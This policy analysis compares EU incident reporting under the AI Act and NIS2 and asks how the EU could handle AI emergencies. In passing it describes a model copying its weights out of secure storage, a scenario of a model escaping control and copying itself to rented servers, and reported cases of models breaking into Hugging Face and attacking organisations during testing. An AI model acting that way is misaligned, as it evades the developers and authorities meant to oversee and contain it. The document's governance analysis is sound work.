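Article 73 requires the provider, the company that develops an AI system or sells it under its own name, to report incidents. An organisation that uses the system is a deployer. For example, if a supermarket chain's recruitment software rejects applicants because of their ethnicity, the chain is the deployer, and the software's maker must report the incident in each country where it happened.

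The time limits in the table are maximums, counted from when the provider or, in some cases, the deployer becomes aware of the incident. The provider must report immediately once it has established that its system caused the harm, or that this is reasonably likely. After a death, it must report as soon as it suspects that its system was the cause. It can send an incomplete report first. The two-day limit also covers a serious incident that is a "widespread infringement", roughly a breach of EU law that harms people's shared interests in several countries.

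The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) treats an AI system as a cause of harm if the harm would not, or probably would not, have happened without it. The link can be indirect, as when a credit-scoring system wrongly labels someone unreliable and a bank then refuses the loan. But the Commission would exclude harm that results from unexpected use or from users' unexpected errors. That exclusion may be hard to apply to AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks by themselves. Users give agents open-ended instructions, and after an accident the provider may be tempted to call the instruction unexpected.

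The requirement that a disruption be "irreversible" excludes even more incidents. In the draft guidance, a disruption is irreversible if, for instance, it destroys specialised equipment that isn't readily available, contaminates water or soil, or corrupts patient records that nobody can reconstruct. A six-hour power cut normally wouldn't count, even if it affected ten million people, though a death during it could still make the incident reportable. If the provider can't tell within two days whether the damage is permanent, the Commission still wants an initial report.

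After reporting, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and correct the fault. The investigation must not alter the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes until the provider has told the authorities. The market surveillance authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures, which may include a product recall, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*. The authority must also immediately notify the Commission of every serious incident.

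Under Article 73, providers that already have equivalent reporting duties under another EU law generally need to report only infringements of fundamental rights. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* gives finance as an example, because financial firms already report major computer incidents under DORA. Makers of AI-based medical devices have a similar exemption.

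### The most capable models

Article 55 requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay" but doesn't specify a number of days. The Commission published the code of practice as one way for developers to meet this and other duties. Developers don't have to sign it, but Article 55 requires those that follow neither an approved code nor a European standard to show another adequate way of complying.

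The code's deadlines start when the developer learns that its model was involved, which may be well after it learns of the incident. A developer that reads about a blackout in the news but doesn't know that its model was running on the grid has no deadline yet.

The initial report covers the harm, the victims, the chain of events, what the developer has done in response and anything it recommends that the authorities do. The root cause analysis can follow later. The developer must send an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

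The cybersecurity category covers cyberattacks, the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and a model copying its own weights out of secure storage. If a model tried three times to send its weights to an outside server and the developer's security system blocked every attempt, these near misses alone wouldn't require the developer to file a report. If a fourth attempt succeeded, the report on it should mention the earlier ones.

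Signatories of the code recognise that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* says it is not yet clear whether this will hold in practice.

### What applies in December 2026

Developers of the most capable models have had to report incidents since August 2025, and the AI Office has been able to enforce this duty since 2 August 2026. The European Commission says it can now demand information and access to a model, require safety measures, fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover, and restrict or recall a model. It prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues", in which officials and developers discuss problems. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that in November 2026 the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

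In July 2026 the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which postponed the main rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts. The regulation belonged to the same package as the single entry point for NIS2 reports, but legislators fast-tracked the AI part, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

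Article 73 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but the amended text in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* postpones the rules that define which systems are high-risk. The most natural reading is that no system is legally high-risk yet, so nobody owes a report under Article 73.

Even after December 2027, systems already on the market will be exempt until their providers significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed. AI agents may not stay exempt for long, because their providers update them often.

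The Commission's guidance is also late. The Act required it by 2 August 2025, but the Commission did not publish a draft for consultation until 26 September 2025, and no final version appears to be public. Model developers have had an official reporting template since 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*.

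### The two laws side by side

| | NIS2 | AI Act, high-risk systems | AI Act, general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Severe disruption, loss or damage, actual or possible | A listed harm that the system caused or probably caused | A listed harm or serious cybersecurity breach that the model led to or probably led to |
| Clock | 24 hours, 72 hours, then a final report a month later | 2, 10 or 15 days | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, then updates and a final report |
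| Recipient | CSIRT or competent authority | Market surveillance authority in each country where the incident occurred, or in some cases the AI Office | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| Near misses | Voluntary reports | No provision | Only as background to a serious incident |
| Sharing between countries | Other affected countries and ENISA, where appropriate | Through the Commission, which authorities must notify immediately | No set procedure in the code's reporting rules |
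| Help for the reporter | First reply within 24 hours where possible, technical support on request | None required | None required |
| Route to ministers | CSIRTs Network, then EU-CyCLONe, then the Council | None specified | None specified |
| Penalties | Maximum fines of at least €10 million or 2% of turnover for essential entities | Each country sets its own | Fines of up to 3% of turnover |

The AI Act has one advantage over NIS2 for incidents that cross borders. The provider of a high-risk system reports directly to every country where the incident occurred, so those countries don't depend on another government to inform them.

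The Digital Omnibus on AI weakened this advantage for some systems. A company that develops both a system and its underlying model now usually reports incidents to the AI Office, though systems for critical infrastructure stay with the national authorities. Under the new text in the European Commission's *Article 75*, the AI Office must then inform the country where the provider or its legal representative is based. If such a system harmed people in Poland and its provider's representative was in Ireland, the AI Office would have to inform Ireland but wouldn't be required to inform Poland.

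### An outage in two countries

Suppose an energy company has a subsidiary in Austria and another in Hungary, each running a local power grid. Both use an AI agent to balance supply and demand. A Dutch firm sells the agent, which runs on a general-purpose model from an American developer that has signed the code of practice.

At hour 0, on a winter morning, the agent misreads data from a faulty sensor and disconnects lines in both countries, cutting power to 400,000 homes. Engineers switch the agent off and restore supply by hour 9. But a surge has destroyed a large transformer at a Hungarian substation, and a replacement will take two years.

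Both subsidiaries know within an hour that the incident is significant. The Dutch firm looks through its logs and tells the American developer on day 5 that its model was involved.

| Report | From | To | Due by | Required in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 early warning | Each subsidiary | CSIRT or competent authority in its own country | Hour 25 | Yes |
| NIS2 incident notification | Each subsidiary | The same | Hour 73 | Yes |
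| AI Act, Article 73 | Dutch firm | Market surveillance authorities in Hungary and probably Austria | About hour 49 | No |
| Code of practice | American developer | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | Day 7 | Yes, under the code |

If the transformer had not broken, the two-day deadlines would not apply, because the engineers restored the power the same day. The Dutch firm and the American developer might then have nothing to report under the AI Act, unless someone had died or suffered serious harm, or the outage had badly damaged property. NIS2 would still require both early warnings.

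If the same outage happened in 2028, and the agent had come onto the market after the new date, the Dutch firm could still dispute its duty to report. Under the AI Act, an AI system for the electricity supply is high-risk if it is a "safety component". The firm would say its agent is meant only to optimise performance, and according to the recitals to the Digital Omnibus on AI, such a system has no safety function. But the new definition also includes components whose failure "endangers the health and safety of persons or property". The regulator would probably have the better argument, since a winter blackout can endanger people's health and safety.

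If the energy company had built the agent itself, it would be the provider under the AI Act, and it already reports under NIS2. If NIS2 counts as an equivalent law, the company would owe an AI Act report only for an infringement of fundamental rights. The draft guidance seems to suggest a wider duty, since it treats an outage that a provider has reported under NIS2 as also being a serious incident under the AI Act if an AI system caused it and the disruption is irreversible. The final guidance should settle this.

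The recipients would have to share some information, but mostly within their own field. The CSIRT or regulator in each country must inform the other country and ENISA where appropriate, as it clearly would be here. If Article 73 of the AI Act applied, the market surveillance authorities would have to notify the Commission immediately. But neither Article 73 nor Article 23 of NIS2 requires the Hungarian CSIRT and market surveillance authority to inform each other, or the AI Office to tell the CSIRTs what the American developer has reported.

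The Hungarian CSIRT could therefore know at hour 25 that an agent had disconnected the lines, while the AI Office might not learn why the model had made the mistake until a week later. The European Commission is the most likely link between them, because it contains the AI Office and also attends EU-CyCLONe. Its *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (July 2026) does little to strengthen that link. Under the plan, governments would assess the preparedness of critical infrastructure mainly through the NIS Cooperation Group. They would involve the AI Board, where they coordinate on the AI Act, only "as appropriate".

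Information about the model could also arrive slowly. If the Hungarian market surveillance authority couldn't finish its investigation without that information, it could ask the AI Office, which has up to 30 days to supply it.

### Why AI Act reports start an investigation

A NIS2 report starts a response, and the CSIRT provides technical support if the company asks for it. An AI Act report mainly starts an investigation. The provider preserves evidence and works out what went wrong, and a regulator decides whether the product can stay on the market. The regulator may order a recall to protect other users, but the Act does not require anyone to help the company while it tries to run its grid by hand.

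This design suits many of the harms on the AI Act's list, which aren't emergencies. If recruitment software has rejected qualified women for two years, the applicants need someone to establish that the software was at fault, and each employer sees too few cases to be sure. In its draft guidance, the Commission lists detecting such patterns as the first aim of Article 73. It also argues that a filter is necessary, because authorities would otherwise receive a stream of reports that require no action.

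Defenders can add that CSIRTs already respond to emergencies in critical sectors, so a second set of responders at the market surveillance authority would cost money and might interfere with the CSIRTs' work. The provider can also warn its customers without waiting for a regulator, and Article 73 requires it to take corrective action without delay.

The design works less well when the same AI system is running in many places. Suppose 30 other energy companies use the Dutch firm's agent, and each has a 2% chance per day of a similar sensor fault that sets off the same failure. If all 30 switched the agent off after one day, an average of 0.6 of them would have had an outage. If the Dutch firm reported after two days and the authority took its full seven days to act, the average would be about five. The firm could prevent most of those outages by warning its customers on the first day, but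 it would lose money and might be sued. NIS2 helps only if the first grid company realises that the agent caused its outage and its CSIRT passes this on.

The AI Act also generally requires a report only after harm has occurred. If an AI agent nearly cut the power, the grid company might have to report it under NIS2, but the agent's maker would have no such duty under Article 73 of the AI Act.

It can also be unclear which incidents developers must report. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that one incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face was reportable but that future ones may not be. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, argues that OpenAI may not have been required to file a report that it did file. A developer will struggle to decide within two days if specialists are still unsure months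 later what the Act requires.

On balance, an investigation is the right default for biased recruitment software but a poor one for an agent that controls a power grid. The EU could keep the present system and require the AI Office and market surveillance authorities to send ENISA any report with a two-day or five-day deadline on the day it arrives. ENISA could then ask the members of both networks at once whether anyone else uses the same system. Such reports should be rare enough that this would add little work, though the Act's confidentiality rules might need a small change. AI companies would still not have to report near misses.

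## Would the same arrangement work for an AI emergency?

Even if ENISA received urgent AI reports on the day they arrived, someone would still have to judge the danger, find a person who could contain it and brief ministers. The EU already has people who do this for cyber incidents. It could use them for AI emergencies too, or copy their arrangement.

EU law doesn't define an AI emergency. The AI Act defines serious incidents but has no equivalent of a large-scale incident or a cyber crisis. A rough definition would be an event in which an AI system causes, or could soon cause, severe harm in several countries, so that governments need to respond together.

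The argument for copying the cyber system has five premises:

1. Someone with a duty to report sees the incident early.
2. Specialists can judge its severity within hours.
3. Officials can reach somebody who is able to contain it.
4. Governments will share what they know.
5. Ministers can decide in time.

Europe's record only partly supports these premises, even for cyber incidents. The EU's auditors found that governments share too little information, and no Council presidency has activated the IPCR for a cyberattack, so the last premise is untested. A copy of the system for AI emergencies would probably have both problems.

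Three hypothetical emergencies each challenge different premises of the arrangement. In the first, criminals use AI agents to attack 2,000 European organisations in a week. In the second, a model escapes its American developer's control, copies itself to rented servers in several countries and keeps running. In the third, a developer testing an unreleased model finds that it can break encryption that banks and governments rely on. Two events in 2026 were similar enough to the second and third cases to suggest who would hear of such an emergency, and when.

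### Who was told in July and December 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* (2026) reports that by 31 July senior Commission officials were saying publicly that developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks.

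It is less clear which formal reports the AI Office received. Herbosch thinks the AI Act required the Hugging Face break-in to be reported. The report that Hennis thinks OpenAI may not have been required to make could have been about this break-in. OpenAI filed no formal report on another incident, known as RubyGems, but a Commission spokesperson said the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*.

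In October the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information. It had judged the documents they volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Bloomberg reported, as cited in Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026), that the Commission also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected any organisations in the EU.

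So at least two months after the disclosures, the EU's AI regulator apparently still didn't know whether there were European victims. CSIRTs are well placed to find out, because they can ask the organisations they already work with to search their systems. The Commission was still assessing the companies' replies in early December.

The second event became public on 2 December, when the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some of the cryptography in current use. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that each had separately found such weaknesses while testing unreleased models. In their joint statement, Anthropic (2026) wrote that the companies had "promptly" told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. The statement does not mention any European authority.

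| Date in 2026 | Who informed whom |
|---|---|
| Summer | AI companies begin private talks with the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another US government body |
| By 3 December | The British cyber agency's US partner tells it of the discovery through classified channels |
| 2 December | The NSA warns the public, citing disclosures from AI companies |
| 3 December | The British agency confirms to journalists that the discovery is new and valid |
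| By 4 December | EU governments are discussing the US warning with one another, and the Commission is consulting internally |
| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI publish their joint statement |

The first entry comes from an Axios report, which *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute* (Constantin, 2026) summarises. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) describes the NSA's warning and how the British agency learned of the discovery. The account of the EU's reaction comes from Politico, as relayed by Zerkalo.az in *Европа опасается новых угроз кибербезопасности из-за недостатка информации из США* (2026). European officials had to compare risks and calm the public without enough reliable information. Bart Preneel, a cryptographer at KU Leuven, told Politico that he expected Europe to get the most important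 information late.

Some EU governments may have known more than they let on, if an ally had told them in confidence.

News reports on the two events do not mention any involvement by ENISA, the CSIRTs Network or EU-CyCLONe. This is only weak evidence that they did nothing, because the networks seldom announce their work.

### Seeing the danger early

Early warnings under NIS2 rely on victims to report incidents. A hospital will almost certainly notice that its servers have been encrypted, and thousands of organisations have the same duty to report, so the CSIRTs can still learn about an attack if one careless company fails to report it.

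The developer of a new AI model may be the only one who can see the danger coming. If an AI agent broke into five companies in five countries, each company would notice an intruder and might report it as an ordinary cyberattack. The CSIRTs Network could spot the common pattern, but it might need the developer's logs to establish that a model was responsible and what it was trying to do.

The developer's duty to report is also less certain than the victim's. The AI Act exempts research, and the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources say the Commission could treat them as failures of risk assessment during internal research, but legal experts have questioned whether the Act covers such failures. A dangerous capability that a developer finds in testing is even less likely to count as a serious incident under the Act, because it has not harmed anyone. Developers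 that follow the code of practice send the AI Office a report on each model they put on the market, so a model they never release might not appear in any report.

A defender of the cyber analogy can reply that developers probably watch their models more closely than most hospitals watch their servers. In December's case, the companies told a government before telling the public. All that was missing was a duty to tell Europe as well, and legislators could create one.

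This is a good reply for models that run on the developer's own servers, but not for stolen models or open ones that anyone can download, because the developer can't see how people use those. The European Commission wrote in its July 2026 Action Plan on cybersecurity and AI that open-source models are narrowing the gap with the most capable ones.

### Judging how bad it is

CSIRTs and crisis managers mostly judge a cyberattack by its effects. They can count closed hospitals and examine infected machines. The severity of an AI emergency may depend on what a model could do next, and nobody can count effects that haven't happened yet.

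The first week of December illustrates the difficulty. On Monday Anthropic published a theoretical attack on the newer encryption standards designed to withstand quantum computers. On Wednesday the NSA cited other, unnamed discoveries and called for faster upgrades, but the same day it and two other US bodies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Bitcoin plunged, and *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the seemingly mixed messages left even cybersecurity experts struggling to tell how severe the threat was.

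However, people with access to the findings could apparently judge them well enough. On Thursday the British agency's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists that the discovery affected algorithms in current use, was separate from Monday's research and posed no immediate threat. Access mattered more than expertise that week, because independent cryptographers may have been just as skilled but hadn't seen the evidence.

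The Commission has been able to demand access to a model since August 2026, but it would need people who can test the model quickly. The Commission says most of the leading external organisations that test models before release are based outside the EU. It plans to support a European evaluation capacity in 2027. Until then, officials in an emergency would probably have to rely on the developer's assessment or a foreign institute's.

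A CSIRT can't examine an AI model in its own office if the model exists only on the developer's servers. Cyber responders depend on suppliers too, as they did on CrowdStrike in 2024, but a CSIRT could still examine a crashed Windows computer itself.

### Reaching someone who can stop it

In some respects, an AI emergency should be easier to contain than a cyber incident. After the CrowdStrike outage, technicians had to repair many machines by hand. If an AI model runs on its developer's own servers, the developer can shut it off there without needing access to users' machines.

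This happened in June 2026, though for a different reason. On 12 June Anthropic announced that it had suspended access to two of its most powerful models after the US Department of Commerce issued an order on national security grounds. Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026) reports that the suspension affected users in Europe and elsewhere. The Commission assessed the practical impact and warned that such controls "should not be discriminatory", according to Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026).

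The episode is encouraging because it shows that a government can get a model switched off. It is also a problem for Europe, because the government that did it was American. A German crisis manager who urgently wanted an American model shut down would have to ask the company or the US authorities. The AI Office can restrict or recall a model on the EU market, but this would do little about a copy running on a rented server outside the EU.

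### Sharing when the secret belongs to someone else

Governments share too little about cyberattacks because they hesitate to reveal their own weaknesses. They should find it easier to talk about a faulty American AI model. Croatia, for example, would be embarrassed to admit that its hospitals had poor passwords, but not to report that someone else's AI agent had broken into them.

But the most important information may not belong to any EU government. In December the companies and the US government held it, and Britain received it as an intelligence partner. An EU government in Britain's position might not have been free to pass it to the other 26 member states. A government with a domestic AI company to protect would have another reason not to share it.

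The United States seems to have an interest in warning Europe, because American banks and companies use the same encryption as European ones and work with them. The NSA did warn the public, but it warned everyone at once, so European officials had no head start in preparing advice. According to Zerkalo.az, Politico compared the situation with the spring of 2026, when Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was highly effective at finding software flaws. Then, too, Europeans had to interpret partial information from the United States.

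### Giving ministers time

In the ports case, everyone acts promptly once the first warning arrives, but ministers' representatives don't meet until the fourth day. That may be fast enough for a container backlog, but a model that is copying itself could have spread to several more countries by then.

Governments could deal with this by making some decisions in advance. The 2017 Blueprint's "permission to act" did this between countries. A similar permission for AI might allow each national crisis authority to order a data centre to disconnect a suspicious server for 72 hours, with ministers reviewing the order afterwards. The permission would need a basis in national law, and data centres would want compensation for mistaken orders.

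Governments sometimes have enough time to respond. The private talks on cryptography began in the summer and the public warning came in December, so European ministers would have had months if someone had told them about the talks.

### The three emergencies compared

| | AI-driven wave of attacks | Model outside its developer's control | Dangerous capability found before release |
|---|---|---|---|
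| First to know | The victims | The developer, and perhaps victims who see an intruder | The developer |
| EU duty to report | NIS2 | NIS2 for covered victims; AI Act for the developer, unless the research exemption applies | None that clearly applies |
| Who can contain it | The victims, with help from CSIRTs and suppliers | The developer, cloud companies and their governments | The developer for the model, and every user of the encryption for the weakness |
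| Time for ministers | Days | Hours or days | Perhaps months, if somebody tells them |
| Most likely failure | Too few responders | Copies beyond anyone's reach | No EU authority hears of it |

**The wave of attacks** fits the existing system best. NIS2's duties don't depend on whether the attacker is a person or a program, and both networks can activate as usual. The main difficulty would be volume. In November, Euronews' *AI is industrialising cyberattacks, says EU cybersecurity agency* (2026) reported ENISA's warning that AI is industrialising cyberattacks and shortening the time exploitation takes.

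Suppose the 2,000 victims are spread evenly over five countries, so each national CSIRT receives 400 early warnings in a week. If each warning takes an analyst four hours, 15 analysts working eight hours a day, seven days a week, can handle 210, leaving 190 victims in each country waiting. If the analysts also used AI and it halved the time per report, the same team could handle 420 and keep up. Officials would still have to decide whether 2,000 small attacks with the same tools count as one large-scale incident, which the Blueprint doesn't settle.

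The escaped model is a harder case. Fears about losing control of AI have grown with the spread of agents, according to CEPS's *Europe needs a more strategic approach for tackling AI risks* (2026). A hospital group that has restored 38 of its 40 servers after a ransomware attack has nearly finished recovering, but if 38 of 40 cloud companies delete their copies of a model, the remaining two copies may be able to spread again. If each company independently has a 95% chance of finding and deleting its copy within a day, the chance that all 40 succeed is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%.

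CSIRTs already have some experience with this problem, because computer worms also spread from a single surviving copy. A large model also needs expensive hardware, which fewer companies rent out, so there are fewer places to search. The CSIRTs Network could be very useful in that search, because NIS2 covers cloud providers and data centres and the national teams can contact them. But at first, only the developer could tell the teams what to search for. Ministers would have little use for sanctions because, as with CrowdStrike's faulty update, there would be no attacker to punish.

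The response to a capability found before release depends on the capability. A weakness in encryption resembles a software flaw, and CSIRTs already have a procedure for handling flaws before the public learns of them, but encryption takes longer to repair. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their systems to the new encryption standards in the first half of 2027, while Britain's deadline for the highest-priority systems is the end of 2030.

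If the model could instead help someone make a dangerous biological virus, a CSIRT would have no procedure to follow and probably no biologist. In either case, telling 27 governments early would increase the risk of a leak, so the companies might reasonably want to start with a few people, whom the EU would have to choose in advance.

### The Commission's Action Plan

The Action Plan of 7 July 2026 is the EU's main policy document on AI and cybersecurity. Much of it relies on existing bodies.

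| Task | Who should do it |
|---|---|
| Assess how well critical infrastructure is prepared | Governments, in the NIS Cooperation Group |
| Share information on AI-driven threats | "Relevant Union networks" |
| Publish guidance on AI-powered attacks | ENISA, with other EU bodies |
| Find ways to exchange threat intelligence with AI companies | ENISA |
| Test AI tools for defenders | ENISA and the Commission's Joint Research Centre |
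| Scan for weaknesses that attackers could exploit with AI | Governments, by converting unused services from the EU Cybersecurity Reserve |

The plan also contains two new measures that could help in an AI emergency. The evaluation capacity planned for 2027 should produce "early warning signals" when it identifies risks, including in biotechnology. And by the end of 2026 the Commission and ENISA are to write a "European Blueprint" on access to AI with advanced cyber capabilities. This document, which is unrelated to the crisis Blueprint despite its name, should encourage companies to tell Europeans early about planned access programmes and include contingency measures in case a company or a foreign authority withdraws a model.

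None of this is an escalation procedure for AI emergencies. The plan doesn't specify who receives the early warning signals or who must then contact whom, and it doesn't mention either of the two cyber networks or the IPCR. The contingency measures come closest, but they are meant for when Europe loses access to a useful model, as it did in June, not for when it has to contain a dangerous one.

In the Commission's defence, the plan is about cybersecurity, and the crisis Blueprint already has an escalation procedure for AI-driven cyberattacks. But the omission matters in the other two cases. If an evaluator found a dangerous capability on a Friday evening, they could send a signal to the AI Office, but the plan sets out no procedure for the AI Office to act on it before Monday.

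### Extend, duplicate or rely on the Council

The EU could fill this gap in three ways. The first, which is closest to the Commission's plan, is to extend the existing networks. Their members already have secure channels, contact lists and some practice working together. The AI Office could join their calls without a new law because it is part of the Commission, which already takes part in both networks.

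The networks deal with incidents that compromise data or computer services. If an AI system gave someone accurate instructions for making a pathogen while its server was working normally, that would not be an incident under the Blueprint. Governments could widen the definition, but crisis managers who already struggle to judge the effects of a cyberattack on gas supplies would then have to assess biological risks too.

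A parallel AI network could bring in the missing specialists. It might consist of the AI Office, national AI regulators and the institutes that test models. The Network of Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is a possible starting point. Britain's AI Security Institute coordinates it, and the AI Office works closely with it. The Commission values it as a place to develop common testing methods and exchange good practice, which is very different from round-the-clock emergency response. Its advantage is that it extends beyond the EU, as the AI companies do.

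The French Senate objected that a larger ENISA would create redundancy and complexity, and this objection applies more strongly to a new network. An AI agent that cuts off electricity would concern both the new network and the existing cyber one, and each might wait for the other. A new network would also take time to build. EU-CyCLONe grew out of discussions in 2019 and got its legal basis only in 2023.

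The third option is to rely on the general crisis arrangements. Writing about von der Leyen's proposed emergency protocol, the EU's security studies institute argued that the EU has enough instruments and needs to combine them better. The argument wasn't about AI, but it applies there too. The IPCR covers crises of every kind, and the presidency could activate it for a dangerous model as it did for hantavirus.

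This option would recreate the gap in the middle of the 2017 Blueprint. The presidency needs an assessment of the danger before it can sensibly decide whether to activate the IPCR, and no body below it is responsible for producing one for AI.

A mixture of the three looks better than any one alone. The cyber networks could handle whatever an AI system does to computers and the services that depend on them. The AI Office could keep a duty officer who can reach the main developers at any hour, assess their reports with outside evaluators, and alert EU-CyCLONe or the presidency, depending on the danger. This would be much cheaper than a new network, but it would rely heavily on one office, which would be both the companies' regulator and their emergency contact. A developer might hesitate to call an office that could fine it 3% of its turnover, so the duty officer would need to be able to assure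 the developer that an early call won't count against it.

### Countries without a common law or Council

Governments outside the EU would have to do without much of what the European system depends on. They have no directive obliging companies in several countries to report on the same terms, no Council to adopt a common response, and no agency like ENISA to act as secretariat.

The voluntary parts are easier to copy. Technical teams around the world already use the Traffic Light Protocol without any law requiring it. EU-CyCLONe began in 2020 with agreed procedures and no legal act, so a group of governments could start an AI equivalent with a contact list, a common severity scale and a yearly exercise. It would probably be weaker than EU-CyCLONe was, because EU-CyCLONe's members belonged to a union with courts, a budget and decades of shared rule-making.

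The group would also need a source of information. The United States gets its own from companies on its territory. According to Constantin, Axios reported that the NSA reviews unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. Britain has its intelligence partnership. A country with neither might first hear of a dangerous model from the news, as many Europeans did in December.

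The G7 could spread information somewhat further, though most countries aren't members. The Commission wants G7 members to cooperate on standards and on evaluating models.

They could instead make reporting a condition of selling a model in their market, as the AI Act does. This works for the EU because few AI companies would want to give up its customers. A country of five million people has much less leverage, so it would do better to join other countries in asking developers to send one report to a shared address.
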